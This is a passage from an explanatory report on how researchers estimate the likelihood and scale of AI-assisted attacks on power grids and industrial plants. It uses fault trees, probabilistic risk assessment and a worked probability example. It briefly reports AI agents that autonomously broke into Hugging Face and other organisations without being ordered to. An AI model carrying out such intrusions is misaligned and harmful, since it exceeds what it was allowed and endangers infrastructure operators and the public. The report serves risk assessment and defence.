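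Papers on large-scale risks from AI often share Kasirzadeh's view that harm builds up gradually. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 of them and concluded that these risks tend to build up over time, but it did not judge whether the papers' claims were plausible. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test her hypothesis. These would need realistic values for repair and outside help as well as for damage, or they could repeat the weakness of the early models of coupled networks.

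Her best argument is that recovery depends on help from places the failure didn't reach. Spain restarted its grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco, and the patients in San Diego had other hospitals to go to. A failure across several regions would remove much of this help. Recovery in Iberia was also quick because the grid's equipment was mostly intact, whereas a large transformer can take two years or more to replace. An attack that destroyed many transformers in several countries at once would be much harder to recover from than any of these outages, but no publicly known intrusion has destroyed many transformers in even one country.

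## How researchers estimate likelihood and scale

No AI-assisted attack is publicly known to have killed people through a waterworks or a power grid, so researchers can't estimate the chance of one by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. They rely on indirect evidence instead. They count lesser incidents, run laboratory tests, simulate failures, and break a possible disaster into steps whose chances they can estimate one at a time. Where data are lacking, they ask experts.

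### Incident counts

Incident counts can show that a kind of harm is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. The eleven best-documented attacks on industrial equipment and refrigeration between 2009 and 2026 caused no known deaths. If each attack had a 24 percent chance of killing someone, there would still be about a 5 percent chance (0.76^11) that all eleven would pass without a death. The record therefore can't rule out a death in nearly one attack in four. With 300 comparable attacks and no deaths, the same reasoning would lower that upper limit to about 1 percent.

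Trends are also hard to interpret. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite a count in which ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87 percent in a year. They judge that AI's contribution to the growth in ransomware and data theft was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They also caution that increases in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

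### Tests and simulations

A laboratory test can show that an AI system is able to do something, but a failed test doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats test results as a lower limit on a model's abilities.

AI systems may succeed less often against a real plant than they do in tests. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can overstate a model's performance if the model saw the answers in training. Results also depend heavily on the test's difficulty. One AI system finished in the top 3 percent of a 2025 hacking contest for school pupils but solved nothing in a professional one.

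A simulation shows what would happen if its assumptions were true. On one small model grid, a 15 percent jump in demand disconnected every generator unless the model included load shedding, in which case it disconnected none. The result helps an operator decide which protection to pay for, but it doesn't show whether anyone will take over enough appliances to cause the jump.

### Fault trees and event trees

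Engineers use a fault tree to work backwards from a harm to its possible causes. For example, if a pressure vessel bursts only when the pressure rises, the safety system fails and the relief valve sticks, the engineer multiplies those three probabilities. The safety system fails if its sensor, computer or shut-off valve fails, so the engineer adds their probabilities to get a rough total. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 percent, the safety system fails about 1 percent of the time.

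An event tree instead starts with a cause, such as a false pressure reading, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works.

Both methods can allow for common-cause failure. Suppose a plant installs two copies of a safety system that fails one time in 100. If the copies fail independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if 10 percent of failures have a cause that affects both copies, such as a software fault, the probability becomes

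0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

or about one time in 925. The second copy is worth far less than it seemed.

These methods work best for parts that wear out, because maintenance records show how often a type of valve sticks. Attackers are harder to include because they look for the weakest branch of the tree and may disable several protections on purpose. Failure rates from wear are therefore a poor guide to what attackers can do.

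### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment combines such trees with estimates of how bad each outcome would be. The nuclear industry uses it to estimate the chance that a reactor's core will be damaged. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it for AI systems, which have few failure records.

The assessors examine a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they build risk pathways, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They look for harm from competence, as when a model breaks into a power company, and from incompetence, as when a model misjudges the pressure in a pipeline. They also imagine one property at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. For example, they might ask what an agent could do if it understood pumps as well as a plant's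 engineers but had no more network access than it has now.

The assessors then assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity level. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The six severity levels have thresholds for deaths, money, jobs and other losses. Past outages and disasters fall in the lower half of the severity scale when measured by deaths alone.

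| Severity level | Minimum deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Iberian blackout, 2025 (at least 8 reported deaths) |
| 2 | 20 | Texas winter storm, 2021 (246 in the official count) |
| 3 | 700 | Hurricane Maria, 2017 (2,975 estimated deaths) |
| 4 | 40,000 | Iraq War |
| 5 | 3.5 million | Second World War |
| 6 | 500 million | A third world war |

The last three examples come from Wisakanto and colleagues. An event's level can depend on which evidence is used. For example, if the journalists' estimate of about 700 excess deaths in Texas is right, the storm belongs on the border of level 3.

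When assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasons and may revise their estimates, a procedure adapted from the Delphi method of consulting experts. The team then keeps the highest estimate that still seems well justified. The final report gives the highest risk found in each category, not the average. Using the highest estimates is a sensible way to avoid missing a danger, but it makes the result a cautious upper estimate rather than a forecast.

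Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people are bad at telling one very small probability from another, and that nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never happened. Assessors may also rely too heavily on the examples they are given, or have a financial interest in the answer. When the paper came out, the accompanying workbook was an early version in initial user testing, and full case studies were still to come. The method can show which assumptions an estimate depends on, so that someone who disagrees can identify which ones they dispute.

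### A pathway without numbers

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six types of risk as pathways from a hazard to an event to a consequence, but does not estimate how likely they are. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive skills, the event is an attack, and the consequences include compromised infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and international conflict. Chin uses the pathways to find places to intervene, from restricting the model to limiting the damage after an attack.

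His historical precedent is Stuxnet, which wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. That damage falls far short of the several million deaths he gives as an example when defining catastrophic risk. Most of the difficulty is in getting from an attack to harm on that scale.

Chin also classifies each risk by features such as intent and the number of AI systems involved. He describes cyberattacks as intentional, carried out by a single agent, and linear in cause and effect. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this description, because about 700 agents took part and nobody had ordered it. It doesn't fit his category for AI that suddenly escapes control either, because that category applies only to a superintelligence. An assessor who relied on these categories could overlook an ordinary agent that gets into a pumping station's systems by accident.

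### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative, and nobody has measured its probabilities. It follows one attempt to injure people through an industrial plant.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the company's network | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The attacker reaches the control system | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The attacker understands the process | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The attacker defeats the protection | 0.05 | 0.05 |
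| People are exposed to the danger | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All five | 0.0003 | 0.0034 |

AI makes each attempt about 11 times as likely to injure someone, although it doesn't change the probability of the last two steps. Much of the increase depends on the third step, understanding the process, where there is little evidence. If AI didn't help attackers with that step, each attempt would be 4.5 times as likely to injure someone.

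If p is the probability of harm in one attempt, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^1000

This gives about 26 percent without AI and 97 percent with it. The average number of harms rises from 0.3 to 3.4.

Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. This matters because attackers who are good at one step tend to be good at others. Suppose half of all attackers have a 40 percent chance at each of two steps, while the rest have no chance at either. The average success rate is 20 percent at each step, and multiplying these averages gives a 4 percent chance of completing both. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 percent.

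Small errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the five estimates without AI could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true figure could be up to 32 times smaller or larger than 0.0003. That uncertainty is greater than the effect of AI in the example. The comparison between the totals with and without AI is more reliable than either total, because a mistake about protection or exposure changes both by the same factor.

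In the bands used by Wisakanto and colleagues, the two results for a single attempt fall in adjacent bands. But their method uses the chance of harm over a period, such as a year. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, the chances are 26 percent and 97 percent. Both fall in the top band, above 10 percent, so the final risk score would be the same with or without AI. Broad bands avoid false precision, but they can fail to show a large change in a danger that was already fairly likely.

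### When every plant has the same flaw

The calculation assumes that protection succeeds or fails independently at each plant. Suppose instead that all 1,000 plants use the same safety device, and that the 5 percent is the chance that its design has a flaw the attackers can exploit. The device would then fail at all the plants or at none of them.

| | Chance of at least one harm | Average number of harms | Average if the shared device is flawed |
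|---|---|---|---|
| Separate protection, without AI | 26% | 0.3 | – |
| Separate protection, with AI | 97% | 3.4 | – |
| Shared protection, without AI | 5% | 0.3 | 6 |
| Shared protection, with AI | 5% | 3.4 | 68 |

Sharing the device makes it less likely that anyone is harmed, since there is a 95 percent chance that the design is sound and nobody gets hurt. But if the design is flawed, attackers with AI cause about 68 harms, while with separate protection the chance of even 50 is practically zero. The average number of harms can't show this difference.

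Real plants fall in between, because they share some equipment but not all of it. Earlier attempts also affect later ones, since attackers reuse whatever worked and defenders may fix the flaw after the first injury. If the attacks came slowly, such a fix would keep the count well below 68. Wisakanto and colleagues call for better ways to model failures shared by several AI systems, which their own method does not yet handle well.

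### Published probabilities

Nobody appears to have published a probability that AI short of general intelligence will cause serious harm through connected equipment. Neither Chin nor Bengio and colleagues' chapter on cyberattacks gives one. The nearest figures cover broader questions.

The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register put the chance of a serious cyberattack on infrastructure, with or without AI, at 5 to 25 percent over two years and rated the impact as moderate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 12 percent among AI experts and about 2 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Those estimates include superintelligence, so they are of little use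 for judging the danger from narrow AI acting through connected devices.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. This is a fair objection to any single probability for the collapse of civilisation. It applies less to a five-step chain, because researchers can measure some of the steps, for example by counting the controllers that still have a default password.

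### How large the harm could be

The argument for large-scale harm depends mostly on shared weaknesses. Attackers reached refrigeration controllers at 700 French sites in one night, and one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI adds more shared dependencies, because otherwise unconnected operators may rely on the same model, software library or update service. AI also lets a small group attack more targets at once. A group willing to kill people could time its attack for a week of hard frost, when an outage would be more dangerous.

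Even so, a global catastrophe would take much more than a blackout. After Hurricane Maria, about one Puerto Rican in 1,100 died over six months in which many people lacked power, phones and clean water. At that rate, 44 million people would have to live in similar conditions for six months for 40,000 to die. The top severity level, 500 million deaths, is about 6 percent of humanity, a worldwide death rate nearly 70 times Maria's.

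A worldwide failure could be deadlier than Hurricane Maria because no unaffected region would be left to send food or fuel, so the comparison doesn't rule out a catastrophe. But it shows that the most extreme scenarios depend far more on famine, war or failed recovery than on the direct effects of the hijacked machines.

### Maschmeyer's trade-off

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer gave a reason to expect limited damage from cyberattacks. Attackers want to act quickly, cause intense effects and control the outcome. Maschmeyer argued that gaining one usually means giving up some of the others, because attackers depend on secretly exploiting a system that someone else built. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so the effects are weaker or less predictable. Stronger effects require longer preparation, during which the victim may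 discover the intrusion.

His evidence came from operations against Ukraine. The 2015 blackout took months of preparation and lasted a few hours. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, did far more damage, but its makers lost control of it. It spread around the world, reached Russian companies and caused losses that the US government estimated at about $10 billion.

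Later attacks fit the pattern fairly well. The French refrigerator attack spread quickly and widely but was mild at most sites. The intruders who used Triton attempted something much more dangerous and accidentally revealed themselves.

AI could weaken the trade-off between speed and intensity by shortening the preparation an attack needs. In a Booz Allen test, a model broke into a laboratory factory in 16 minutes, but it didn't push a process into a dangerous state, so the test is weak evidence that attackers can now have both.

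A better reply to Maschmeyer is that some attackers don't need control. Maschmeyer asked whether cyber operations are useful to states, which usually want a particular result. A group that only wants destruction would count NotPetya's spread as a success. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no strategy that a loss of control could disrupt.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They think how quickly organisations adopt a model matters more than what it can do in a laboratory, and adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill. They also think defences belong mainly outside the model, because a model that writes a program often lacks information about how the program will be used. Defenders can use AI too, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers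 do.

How plants use AI supports them, since language models mostly don't control equipment such as valves. However, Thapa and colleagues say that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to check it. They also describe "shadow AI", tools that staff use without approval to troubleshoot faults or write code, for example. Such use wouldn't appear in a company's own account of how cautious it is.

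Slow adoption also does not restrain attackers. Bengio and colleagues note that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to use AI tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers have no such worry. In 2026, for example, AI agents broke into organisations that had not chosen to use them, so those organisations' caution did not protect them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect few accidents with AI controllers for now, but a much weaker reason to expect few attacks.

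### What the international report concludes

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with contributions from more than 100 experts, including Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. They list attacks on critical infrastructure among the crimes that AI can assist, and they find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. But they conclude that nobody can yet tell whether AI has made cyberattacks more numerous or more severe overall. So far, AI has mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger.

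Part of the chapter, published in February 2026, is already out of date. The chapter said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, partly because models lost track of long tasks. In July, OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack over three days. Later in the year, models worked through a hardened test network for 15 hours or more. The chapter's conclusion about severity has held up better, since no public report shows that any of these agents changed what a machine did.

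### Biases in the evidence

Secrecy makes attacks look rarer than they are. It probably also makes the typical intrusion look more damaging, because a fire or a blackout is harder to conceal than a break-in that defenders stopped.

Security companies fund many of the tests, choose the tasks and sell protection against the threats they test. AI developers have mixed incentives, because a dangerous model sounds impressive to customers but alarming to regulators. Findings from both groups can still be right, and they deserve the most trust when they go against the funder's interest, as Dragos's reassuring conclusion about current models did.

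Many tests and simulations leave out the people who run the equipment. Thapa and colleagues find that AI-security research often assumes a controlled setting and a model that researchers can inspect. Industrial plants have old equipment, sealed products from suppliers and few chances to stop for a test. Adding operators to a simulation could raise or lower the estimated harm, since a person may close a valve in time or follow the AI's bad advice.

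The absence of a past catastrophe is also weak evidence about the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 1 percent a year from 2010 to 2026, there would have been an 84 percent chance of getting through those 17 years without one. At a tenth of that risk, 0.1 percent a year, the chance would have been 98 percent, so the record is almost equally consistent with both figures. It does count against very high estimates, because at 20 percent a year there would have been only a 2 percent chance of no catastrophe. But attackers had no capable AI for most of that period, so the record is less useful for estimating the risk in 2027 than in 2017.
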